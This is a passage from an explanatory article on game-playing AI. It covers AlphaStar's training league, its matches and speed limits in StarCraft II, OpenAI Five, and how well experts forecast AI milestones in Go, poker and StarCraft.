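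Suppose AlphaStar's estimate is 0.1 when it builds a second base, and the estimate then rises to 0.4. It next sends its army into a trap, the estimate falls to −0.6, and it loses. If training used only the final result, the second base would score −1, which is 1.1 below the initial estimate, so AlphaStar would become less likely to build one. UPGO stops at the trap and scores the base at 0.4, which is 0.3 above the initial estimate, so AlphaStar becomes more likely to build one. Adding UPGO raised the win rate in DeepMind's test from 73% to 82%.

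### What happened without human games

Trial and error also makes it hard for a StarCraft program to discover new strategies. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units, for example, will use aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. Random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen actions needed to build an air force and use it properly.

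DeepMind used human games to keep such options open. Throughout reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was penalised when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some games it was also rewarded for following a strategy summary taken from a human game. The table gives ratings from a smaller version of the training, which used one map, one race and none of the specialised opponents, called exploiters, described below.

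| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1540 |

The game's "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418 on this scale, and a program that does nothing is rated 0. A 400-point lead means winning about 84% of games, slightly less than on the usual Elo scale. The program that learned without human games would therefore lose to the "Very Easy" opponent about three times in four.

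AlphaStar needed more than a head start from human games. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and DeepMind gained another 380 by also penalising departures from human play. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without any human games. The StarCraft tests show that AlphaStar needed human games at this scale of training, but the tests were short, and an early DeepMind program learned to beat the built-in opponents through self-play alone. A longer run or a better method might therefore make human games unnecessary.

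### Why self-play goes round in circles

StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest version may keep beating that version without getting stronger overall. It may learn to stop early attacks, for example, and later lose to them again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls this problem forgetting.

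One remedy, fictitious self-play, draws opponents equally from all earlier versions of the program. In theory, the mixture of strategies it produces approaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. In practice, the program spends most of its time playing old versions that it already beats easily. DeepMind compared several ways of choosing opponents.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Win rate against the hardest earlier version |
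|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All earlier versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, with more games against hard ones | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half earlier versions with more games against hard ones | 1540 | 71% |

On average over training, the program trained by plain self-play lost more than half its games against whichever earlier version of itself was hardest to beat. Its rating was nearly as high as the best method's, so a test of average strength would hardly have revealed this weakness.

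To choose harder opponents more often, DeepMind gave each one a weight based on *x*, AlphaStar's win rate against it:

chance of drawing an opponent = (1 − *x*)*ᵖ* / sum of (1 − *x*)*ᵖ* over all the opponents

A larger *p* means more games against the hardest opponents. The example below uses *p* = 2. Its last column uses another rule from the same paper, with weights of *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

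| AlphaStar's win rate | Weight, (1 − *x*)² | Chance of being drawn | Chance with weights *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The weighting matters most when only one opponent exploits a weakness. Suppose AlphaStar wins 90% of its games against each of 99 opponents and 20% against one more. If opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would play that last opponent in only 1% of its games and get little practice against it. With the squared weights, it plays that opponent in 39% of its games. KataGo's ordinary self-play did not weight opponents this way, which may be one reason its weakness involving large rings of stones lasted so long.

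### The league

Weighted matchmaking helps fix a program's weakness only if some opponent can already exploit it. DeepMind therefore included programs in the league that were trained to find and exploit weaknesses in the others.

- **Main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against all past members of the league, with more games against the hard ones. The other 15% went to past opponents they could no longer beat and to successful exploiters.
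- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, looked for weaknesses in the main agents. If they were losing badly, they practised against older versions first.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of all these programs as new opponents. It added a copy of a main exploiter once the exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and the exploiter then started again from the imitation network. An exploiter could be useful without being good all round, because a crude surprise attack that beat the main agent forced it to learn a defence. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's mistakes.

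Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 opponents. In the smaller tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

Among the Protoss programs, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. They found about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were making real progress, though they still had weaknesses that no exploiter had found.

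### The matches against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind first tested an early version of AlphaStar in private in December 2018, against the professionals Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). It published the results on 24 January 2019 in a separate announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019).

| Opponent | Date | AlphaStar's view of the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLO | 12 December 2018 | Everything visible to its units, all at once | AlphaStar won 5–0 |
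| MaNa | 19 December 2018 | Everything visible to its units, all at once | AlphaStar won 5–0 |
| MaNa | 24 January 2019 | One screen at a time | MaNa won 1–0 |

All the games used the same map, and both sides always played Protoss. This put TLO at a disadvantage because he specialises in Zerg. MaNa was a better test because he specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind ranked him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

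AlphaStar's five straight wins over MaNa, like AlphaGo's five over Fan Hui, were unlikely to be luck. But AlphaStar was a group of programs with different strategies, and a different one played each game, so MaNa could not learn from one game how to beat the program he would face in the next. The wins are therefore weak evidence of how any one of the programs would do in a longer match.

For the January game, DeepMind trained a new version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. MaNa noticed that it responded badly to raids on its base and kept raiding until he won. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that the new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's own games, programs with about that much training lost to the December versions 94% of the time.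 The loss therefore does not show that AlphaStar's earlier wins depended on its wider view, although the camera probably made it harder for AlphaStar to handle events in two places at once.

### The dispute over speed

StarCraft rewards players who can act quickly. A player with a smaller army can still win a battle by pulling back each damaged unit before it dies and concentrating fire on the right enemies. Simple programs had long done this at thousands of actions a minute, though they did not play the rest of the game well.

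DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Five days later, the company added that TLO's way of using his keyboard had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

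Korzekwa found that MaNa's fastest five seconds in the second game came near the start, when he was rapidly switching between selecting his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar's came during the battle that probably decided the game. Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's games with 15 games between professionals.

| Peak speed over five seconds | Actions per minute |
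|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, typical | 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat, typical | 200–350 |
| Professionals in combat, highest that Korzekwa thought plausible | 400–450 |
| AlphaStar, lowest peak in any of its wins against MaNa | just under 500 |

AlphaStar exceeded 400 actions a minute in combat on 14 occasions, without wasted clicks or missed targets. Korzekwa concluded that it had probably won through speed. His figures are approximate, because he was not an expert player and had to judge which actions belonged to combat. But they are a better basis for comparison than DeepMind's averages, which mixed decisive battles with quiet periods.

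DeepMind had set AlphaStar a loose speed limit of 50 actions in any five seconds, equivalent to 600 a minute. Ars Technica noted that this seemed to allow all 50 in a single second, according to Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?*. The same discussion quotes the critic Aleksi Pietikäinen, who wrote that AlphaStar was winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution".

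In DeepMind's internal ratings, a camera version of AlphaStar was almost as strong as the original. But those ratings came from games between programs that all had the same speed advantage, so they cannot show how much it helped against people.

### Ninety games on the public server

For its second test, DeepMind tightened the limits with advice from TLO, who had joined the project. AlphaStar now had to use a camera, and it could take at most 22 different actions, including camera moves, in any five seconds. Each action could count as up to three on the game's own counter, because it combined selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target. The delay between an observation and the resulting action averaged about 110 milliseconds. AlphaStar also set its own wait between observations, which averaged 370 milliseconds.

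From July 2019, AlphaStar played on Blizzard's European server against people who had agreed to the possibility of facing it but did not know when they would. It used anonymous accounts and played all three races. The server assigned its opponent and one of four maps for each game.

The trial did not stay fully secret. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then spread the final version's games over several accounts and used Blizzard's formula to calculate its ratings from the results. The table shows how it did.

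| AlphaStar's race | Games won, out of 30 | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5835 | 99.76% |

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players. About 90,000 people had a ranking on the European server, so roughly 60 ranked above AlphaStar's Protoss program, 130 above its Terran program and 220 above its Zerg program. The version trained only by imitation had placed above 84% of players, so reinforcement learning in the training league took AlphaStar from good amateur play to Grandmaster, the game's highest league.

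With only 30 games for each race, the ratings have a 95% margin of error of roughly 250 to 300 points. They are still much better evidence than the ten private wins, because AlphaStar faced many different opponents on equal terms, and they had no special reason to play unusually.

### Whether the new limits answered the critics

DeepMind measured how many effective actions AlphaStar and human players made on the server, leaving out most repeated clicks. A player's peak rate is the rate that the player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

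| Race | AlphaStar's average | Human average | AlphaStar's peak | Human peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar acted slightly faster than people on average, but its peak rates were much lower. Peak rates count actions both in and out of combat, and a Zerg player can produce a very high one by holding down a key to order many units at once. In the games Korzekwa checked, which players had identified as AlphaStar's, the highest rate he saw was about 380 actions a minute, and it did not occur in combat.

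DeepMind also varied the limit on actions in smaller training runs. Halving it lowered AlphaStar's rating only from 1540 to 1536. Doubling it lowered the rating to 1411, perhaps because the program spent its training on controlling units more finely and learned fewer strategies. The opponents were other programs, but these results are good evidence that AlphaStar no longer depended on the fastest play its limits allowed.

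The new limits largely answered the complaint about bursts of speed, but they left AlphaStar some advantage in accuracy. It could select any set of units directly, while people have to drag a box around them or assign them to a key in advance. It also never pressed a wrong key. Players who watched the replays noticed actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. TLO said that its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that it missed things when several happened at once. He is a good judge of this, but he also co-authored the paper.

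### How AlphaStar compared with the best players

The ratings do not suggest that AlphaStar was stronger than the best professionals. Blizzard's formula predicts a player's chance of winning from the difference between two ratings:

chance of winning ≈ Φ(difference / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal players each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player with a 568-point lead has an 84% chance. TLO's average rating over his 200 most recent games was 6336. By this formula, AlphaStar had a 46% chance of beating him when it played Protoss, 31% when it played Terran and 19% when it played Zerg. The final version was therefore probably no stronger than TLO, a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0 when he was playing an unfamiliar race and the program had looser limits.

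AlphaStar also made mistakes that skilled people rarely make. Korzekwa describes games in which it trapped its own units behind its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck or kept using a strategy that was clearly failing. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Most opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not measure how easily people could learn to exploit it.

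Researchers disagreed about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at StarCraft so soon. Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who studies StarCraft programs, thought AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level" and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

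A few days later, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in California on 1 and 2 November 2019, could play against AlphaStar at public computers, as Digital Trends reported. Joona Sotala, the 2018 world champion, who plays as Serral, tried it there and lost 4–1. Posts in a forum thread that includes youngjiddle (2019) give this score and add that he could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keys. AlphaStar seems to have played all three races, mostly Protoss, and to have lost its only game as Terran, though one post describes the games as Zerg against Zerg.

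That setting makes the result hard to interpret. Serral had no time to prepare, and he was probably well below his normal level because professionals rely on keys they have practised for years. Four wins in five games is also weak evidence by itself, as it was in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Another strong player at the same event, also without his own equipment, reportedly won seven of his ten games and was beating AlphaStar more easily by the end.

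The win over Serral shows that AlphaStar could beat a world-class player under informal conditions, but the 90 games on the public server, which put it below the top professionals, are stronger evidence. The version with human-like limits therefore does not qualify as superhuman. The December 2018 version might qualify in one-off Protoss games on a single map, but mainly because of its speed. Korzekwa (2020) likewise judges in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* that the win over MaNa put AlphaStar at a high professional level without showing that it was the stronger player in general.

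### OpenAI Five and later StarCraft programs

Meanwhile, OpenAI had built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five characters called heroes. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, then won 99.4% of its games in an open online event. This is a stronger result against top players than AlphaStar's, but the game was more restricted. Vinyals and colleagues note that OpenAI Five used simplified rules and a small selection of heroes, relied on hand-written code for some decisions, and did not have to use a camera.

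OpenAI Five also learned without human games, which AlphaStar could not do. One likely reason is that OpenAI rewarded its system for useful steps during a game, such as gaining resources, so the system received feedback before the game ended.

DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete after the 2019 results, but other groups continued with far less computing power. *SCC* (2021) describes StarCraft Commander, which used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing power and beat top professionals in a live event. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) improved the league by giving exploiters particular strategies to pursue, which helped them find weaknesses more efficiently. It also trained its programs to respond to the opponent's actions during the game, which AlphaStar had often failed to do.

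In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), DeepMind studied how much a program can learn about StarCraft II from recorded human games alone. The best program won 90% of its games against an earlier version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human play.

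## What had been forecast, and when it happened

Some forecasts put these wins far too late, but others were close. People usually say the wins came years ahead of schedule, especially in Go. The table compares the best-known forecasts with the actual dates. For poker and StarCraft II, the forecast is the date by which a group of researchers, taken together, gave AI a 50% chance of success.

| Game | Forecaster | Made in | Forecast date | Actual date |
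|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arimaa | Omar Syed, the game's inventor | about 2002 | 2020 or later | April 2015 |
| Go | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | about 2097 or later | 2016–2017 |
| Go | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chip designer for Deep Blue | 2007 | by 2017 | 2016–2017 |
| Go | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | 2015 | 2016–2017 |
| Go | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | about 2024 | 2016–2017 |
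| Go | Michael Bowling, poker researcher | 2015 | by 2020 | 2016–2017 |
| Poker | 37 machine-learning researchers | 2016 | early 2020 | July 2019, if Pluribus counts |
| StarCraft II | 24 machine-learning researchers | 2016 | mid-2022 | AlphaStar fell short in 2019 |

The dates for Go range from AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol to its win over Ke Jie, when the evidence became strong that it was superhuman.

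### Arimaa

Syed's $10,000 prize was open until 2020, and he did not expect to pay it soon. He estimated on the official Arimaa site that a program using only look-ahead would not beat the best human player until at least 2020, even if hardware kept improving at the same rate. He knew that programs could skip many positions, but thought Arimaa's huge number of possible moves would still leave too many for a deep search.

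SHARP won about five years before that date, on an ordinary computer. Syed had allowed for an earlier win if advances in AI made programs choose moves more as people do. SHARP partly fits that exception, because it had learned from expert games which moves were worth considering, but it was still a look-ahead program. Syed mainly underestimated how much of the game tree good software could skip.

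David Fotland, who wrote the early champion program Bomb, made the opposite mistake. In *Humans Regain Victory in Man vs. Machine Match*, a 2004 press release from the International Computer Games Association, he said he had at first expected to win the prize. The game was new and nobody played it well yet, so for a while his program was at least as strong as any person. Then people improved quickly and found strategies that he could not easily program. A forecast about beating the best players therefore has to allow for those players improving, especially in a new game.

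### Where "a decade early" came from

In January 2016 Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, a professional ranked about 630th in the world, "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March 2026 Hassabis made a similar claim about a different match, against Lee Sedol, writing that AlphaGo had beaten a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible".

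Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, named Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, and people at DeepMind as having predicted this. In 2014 a Wired reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without a head start. He replied, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions.

Other writers dropped his caution when they repeated the forecast. Big Think's summary of the Wired article turned one person's "maybe ten years" into a prediction by "experts" that computer dominance in Go was "at least 10 years out". After the Fan Hui match, The Escapist reported in *Google's AI Masters Go Board Game A Decade Early* that the program had arrived "ten years earlier than science predicted".

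After the Fan Hui result, Coulom said, "It happened faster than I thought," according to Netimperative. Few people knew more about Go programs, but his guess was about eight years too late even for the later win over Lee. Other forecasts were much further off. In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

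### The forecasts for Go that were close

Brundage also found forecasts that had been nearly right. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake people in four years. He was one year early if we count AlphaGo's win over Lee, or two if we count its win over Ke Jie. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had just solved limit hold'em, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. The game developer Alex Champandard recalled that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

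*Cracking Go* (Hsu, 2007) had predicted even earlier that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie just inside that limit. But Hsu expected the machine to succeed by brute-force search, as Deep Blue had in chess, whereas AlphaGo relied on learned networks to decide where to search.

Brundage concluded that the "decade early" claim arguably came from "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". That is fair, but his own counterexamples also come from only a handful of people. Yamashita's forecast looks less impressive given that progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage concedes that a new calculation a year before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date. Bowling's answer was an upper limit, so a win in any year up to 2020 would have made it correct.

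Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go from before AlphaGo, so we don't know what the typical expert expected. The known forecasts show only that well-informed people disagreed. Those who worked on game programs gave dates ranging from 2015 to about 2024.

Experts also disagreed when they had far more evidence. After the Fan Hui match, Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee might still win in March. CNRS News, from France's national research centre, reported that a player of Lee's strength would have easily beaten the October version, and that DeepMind's engineers agreed. But DeepMind had been improving AlphaGo since October. On the eve of the March match, Brundage extrapolated from the relationship between AlphaGo's computing power and its rating, allowed for likely software improvements, and gave it "a very good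 chance" against Lee.

### What researchers expected in 2016

For poker and StarCraft II, a survey provides better evidence than scattered quotations. In May and June 2016, shortly after the Lee match, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Each person considered only a few milestones, so only a small group answered for each game.

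AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. The three relevant milestones were:

- **Poker:** "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker."
- **StarCraft:** "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with the condition "given a video of the screen".
- **Go with limited training:** "Defeat the best Go players", while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played".

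Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves to find when the group as a whole put the chance at 50%.

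| Milestone | Respondents | Even chance, all answers combined | Median years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 37 | 3.6 years | 1, 3 and 5.5 | 70% |
| StarCraft | 24 | 6 years | 2, 5 and 10 | 70% |
| Go with limited training | 42 | 17.6 years | 3.5, 8.5 and 19.5 | 10% |

The 2016 answers behind these figures varied widely, as Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Twenty people estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of success at poker. Their answers ranged from immediately to 15 years, with the middle half between two and five years. Only 12 people did the same for StarCraft, and their answers ranged from two to 60 years, with the middle half between four and eight and a half years. Another 12 estimated the chance of success at StarCraft within ten years, and their answers ranged from 5%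 to 100%. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 55% for this group, while AI Impacts reports 70%.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts, most of all for Go. People who gave dates typically expected a 50% chance of success within 8.5 years, while those who gave probabilities typically expected only a 10% chance within ten years.

### The Go milestone that is still open

The limit on training games made the Go milestone much harder than what AlphaGo had done. Survey respondents read that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, already more than Lee's total, before it began self-play. AlphaGo Zero played roughly a hundred times Lee's total in its first three days.

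In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked all 32 milestones and judged that nobody had met this one. None of the leading Go programs described in earlier sections comes close. The combined forecast of 17.6 years runs until early 2034 and could still prove right, but the shorter estimate of 8.5 years ran out around the end of 2024.

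Perhaps few people have tried, because self-play games are easy to generate and a lab that wants a strong Go program has little reason to limit their number. The Rethink Priorities analysis guessed that, if top labs had attempted the neglected milestones a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two from a list of four that included this one. It put little weight on the guess.

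### Whether Pluribus could win the World Series of Poker

Zhang and colleagues and Rethink Priorities both count Pluribus as having met the poker milestone. Grace was less sure in *Atari early* (2020), because the World Series of Poker includes several kinds of poker and Pluribus played only no-limit Texas hold'em. One commenter replied that they would have read the question as referring only to the Main Event, which is no-limit hold'em. Chris Ferguson, who won that event in 2000, was one of the professionals who played against Pluribus.

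The Main Event, however, differs from the games Pluribus played. Another commenter pointed out that its players mostly have to win at tables of nine or ten, whereas Pluribus played at tables of six. In early 2016, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* had named ten-player no-limit poker as the game that computers would struggle to win "for a while". Pluribus also played only with fixed stacks. It never adapted to weak opponents, so it would win less than it could from a field with many amateurs.

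"Well enough to win" is also vague, because a tournament involves so much luck that an ordinary entrant has a small chance of winning and even the world's best player will usually lose. If the phrase means playing as well as the professionals who do win, Pluribus probably met that standard in hold'em. Neither Pluribus nor any human player would meet a standard of being more likely than not to win.

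Even if Pluribus counts, the survey's accuracy depends on how one combines the answers. The plain median of three years gives mid-2019, when the Pluribus result appeared. The original combined figure of 3.6 years gives early 2020. Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers by a method less sensitive to extreme ones and got mid-2021, so they describe Pluribus as about two years early. The definition of "feasible" adds as much as another year to the error, because a task that a lab finished in July 2019 was feasible by July 2018 at the latest. On any of these readings, the forecast was about right or too late by three years at most.

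### Whether AlphaStar beat "the best"

AlphaStar did not meet the StarCraft milestone as written. The final version reached Grandmaster level but was probably no stronger than the professional TLO, who was not among the very best. Its network also received a list of units and their properties rather than video of the screen. Zhang and colleagues agree that AlphaStar did not beat the best players, but they wrongly say it used video.

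Rethink Priorities first counted the milestone as met, then changed its verdict after readers objected. One reader thought either verdict was reasonable. The milestone sets no limit on speed, and DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar down to make the contest fair. A program with no speed limit might have beaten anyone, and a lab could perhaps have trained another network to turn the screen image into the list of units AlphaStar needed as input.

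This is a reasonable argument that the task was feasible by 2019, but nobody demonstrated it, and DeepMind moved on to other problems. The forecast date of mid-2022 was too early if only a public demonstration counts, but it may have been about three years too late if feasibility is enough.

### Scoring the survey

Rethink Priorities graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

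(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The analysis took the median chance of each milestone being feasible within 5.5 years of the survey, rounded to 10%, 50% or 90%. The three game milestones work out as follows.

| Milestone | Chance given | Verdict | Squared error |
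|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 90% | Met | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| StarCraft | 50% | Not met | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Go with limited training | 10% | Not met | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average score for these three is 0.09. For all 32 milestones it was 0.21, a little better than forecasting 50% every time. The score would have been 0.26 if every forecast date had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been two-thirds as far away. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31. Rethink Priorities took this as modest evidence that the researchers had a sense of both the overall pace of progress and the order in which the milestones would be reached.

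The dispute over AlphaStar doesn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Other verdicts can change it considerably. Counting a milestone with a 10% forecast as met raises its error from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 milestones. Zhang and colleagues decided that DeepMind's program Agent57 had met a milestone for Atari video games in 2020, but Rethink Priorities marked it as not met. Counting it as met would raise the overall score to about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The score therefore depends too much on individual verdicts to show much skill.

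About 70% of the total error came from six milestones that the analysis counted as met despite a forecast of only 10%. They included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Rethink Priorities concluded that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing text and code, and slower than forecast in robotics and game playing. So in the years after AlphaGo, researchers tended to expect too much from AI in games, although some of the gap arose because no major lab tried the remaining games. For example, the survey gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players at Angry Birds within four years, and no AI had done it by early 2023.

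### The 2019 follow-up

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran a second survey and used forecasts from 296 researchers. They left out poker because Pluribus had already won, and did not repeat the StarCraft or Go questions. For 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys, the new forecasts were earlier. This probably understates the change in opinion, because Zhang and colleagues now asked when someone would publicly achieve each milestone, a harder test than when it would be feasible.

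The Atari milestone shows that even short-range forecasts can be poor. The 2019 respondents put the chance of success by 2024 at 50%, and DeepMind announced Agent57 about six months after they answered.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the 2016 milestones AI had reached by the start of 2022. They counted two, Atari and poker, while the forecasts had implied about four, with a plausible range from one to seven. Thirteen months later, Rethink Priorities counted ten. Some of the increase was real progress, but much of it came from different standards, since Zhang and colleagues did not count language tasks that nobody had formally tested.

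A commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis pointed to a 2022 survey in which researchers predicted that several milestones were still years away, though AI had already reached them. The commenter suspected that the 2016 group had been partly lucky.

### How much depends on whom one quotes

Syed's and Coulom's forecasts were clearly too late, by about five and eight years respectively, and Hut's was too late by some eight decades. Hsu, Yamashita and Bowling were close on Go. The 2016 respondents were reasonably accurate on poker, but whether their StarCraft forecast was too early or too late depends on what the milestone is taken to require.

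Selective quotation affects accounts of Go more than those of the other games. AlphaGo's win over Lee came eight years earlier than Coulom had forecast, but a year later than Yamashita had. Some experts did feel that the win came "a decade early", but there is no evidence that this was the general view.

The 2016 survey does not show what experts expected before AlphaGo, because its respondents answered after the Lee match. Their forecasts for poker were more accurate, perhaps partly because of what they had just learned from Go, and they were also forecasting only a few years ahead.

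## Whether the advances were sudden

Steady progress can still surprise forecasters, so comparing a program's strength with the earlier trend is a better test of suddenness. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Across 37 technological trends, Grace (2020) reported ten events that had clearly caused large jumps and five that had caused moderate ones.

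### Go programs before AlphaGo

Go players measure differences in strength in stones. One stone is about one amateur grade, and is roughly the head start that a player one stone weaker needs for an even game. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that around half of the gain came from faster hardware. Doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, with somewhat smaller gains from each further doubling.

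Progress was uneven from year to year. The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, let its winner challenge teenage trainee professionals. The head start that programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall at all in another three years. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors hardly helped between about 2000 and 2006. They became useful again with Monte Carlo tree search, and from late 2014 programmers began to try neural networks.

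The same site has a rule for comparing games with different head starts. A head start of *n* stones counts as *n* − ½. A 9-dan professional is level with a 9-dan amateur, and each professional grade counts as a third of a stone, so a 2-dan professional is level with a 6⅔-dan amateur. Kyu grades are below dan grades, and 1 kyu, the highest, is just below 1 dan. The table applies this rule to four results.

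| Date | Program | Result | Implied amateur grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1997 | Handtalk | Won two of three games against 6-dan trainees, with an 11-stone start | About 6 kyu |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone start | About 5½ dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 | Above 6⅔ dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 | About 9 dan or higher |

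Between 1997 and 2013 programs gained about ten stones, or two thirds of a stone a year, which is slower than Grace's estimate. They still needed three and a half stones to match the best professionals. They would have gained those by late 2016 at Grace's rate, or by about 2018 at the slower one. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, so it was between several months and a little over two years ahead of the trend. The estimate is rough because each grade in the table depends on only a few games.

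### A bigger lead over other programs

AlphaGo looks much further ahead when compared with other programs. On a single machine, it was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, its strongest rival. AlphaGo still won 77% of the games when Crazy Stone started with four stones, which implies a remaining lead of about 210 points. The handicap was therefore worth about 750 points, or 215 per stone if it is counted as a head start of three and a half stones. By that measure, AlphaGo was four and a half stones ahead of Crazy Stone, which is four or five years of progress at Grace's rate.

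This probably exaggerates AlphaGo's strength against people. Four and a half stones above Crazy Stone's 2013 level would be 10 dan, which is better than Lee Sedol, yet experts thought Lee would easily have beaten the October 2015 version of AlphaGo.

The two measures differ even more for AlphaGo Zero. Its rating in October 2017 was over 3,200 points above Crazy Stone's, or 15 stones at 215 points each. That would put it well over ten years ahead of the trend, enough for a moderate jump. Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026 suggests a much smaller lead. He beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone start, so the best programs may be only about two stones stronger than the best player. If AlphaGo Zero was also two stones stronger, it was at about 11 dan. The earlier trends would have reached 8½ to 10 dan by then, which would put it one to four years ahead.

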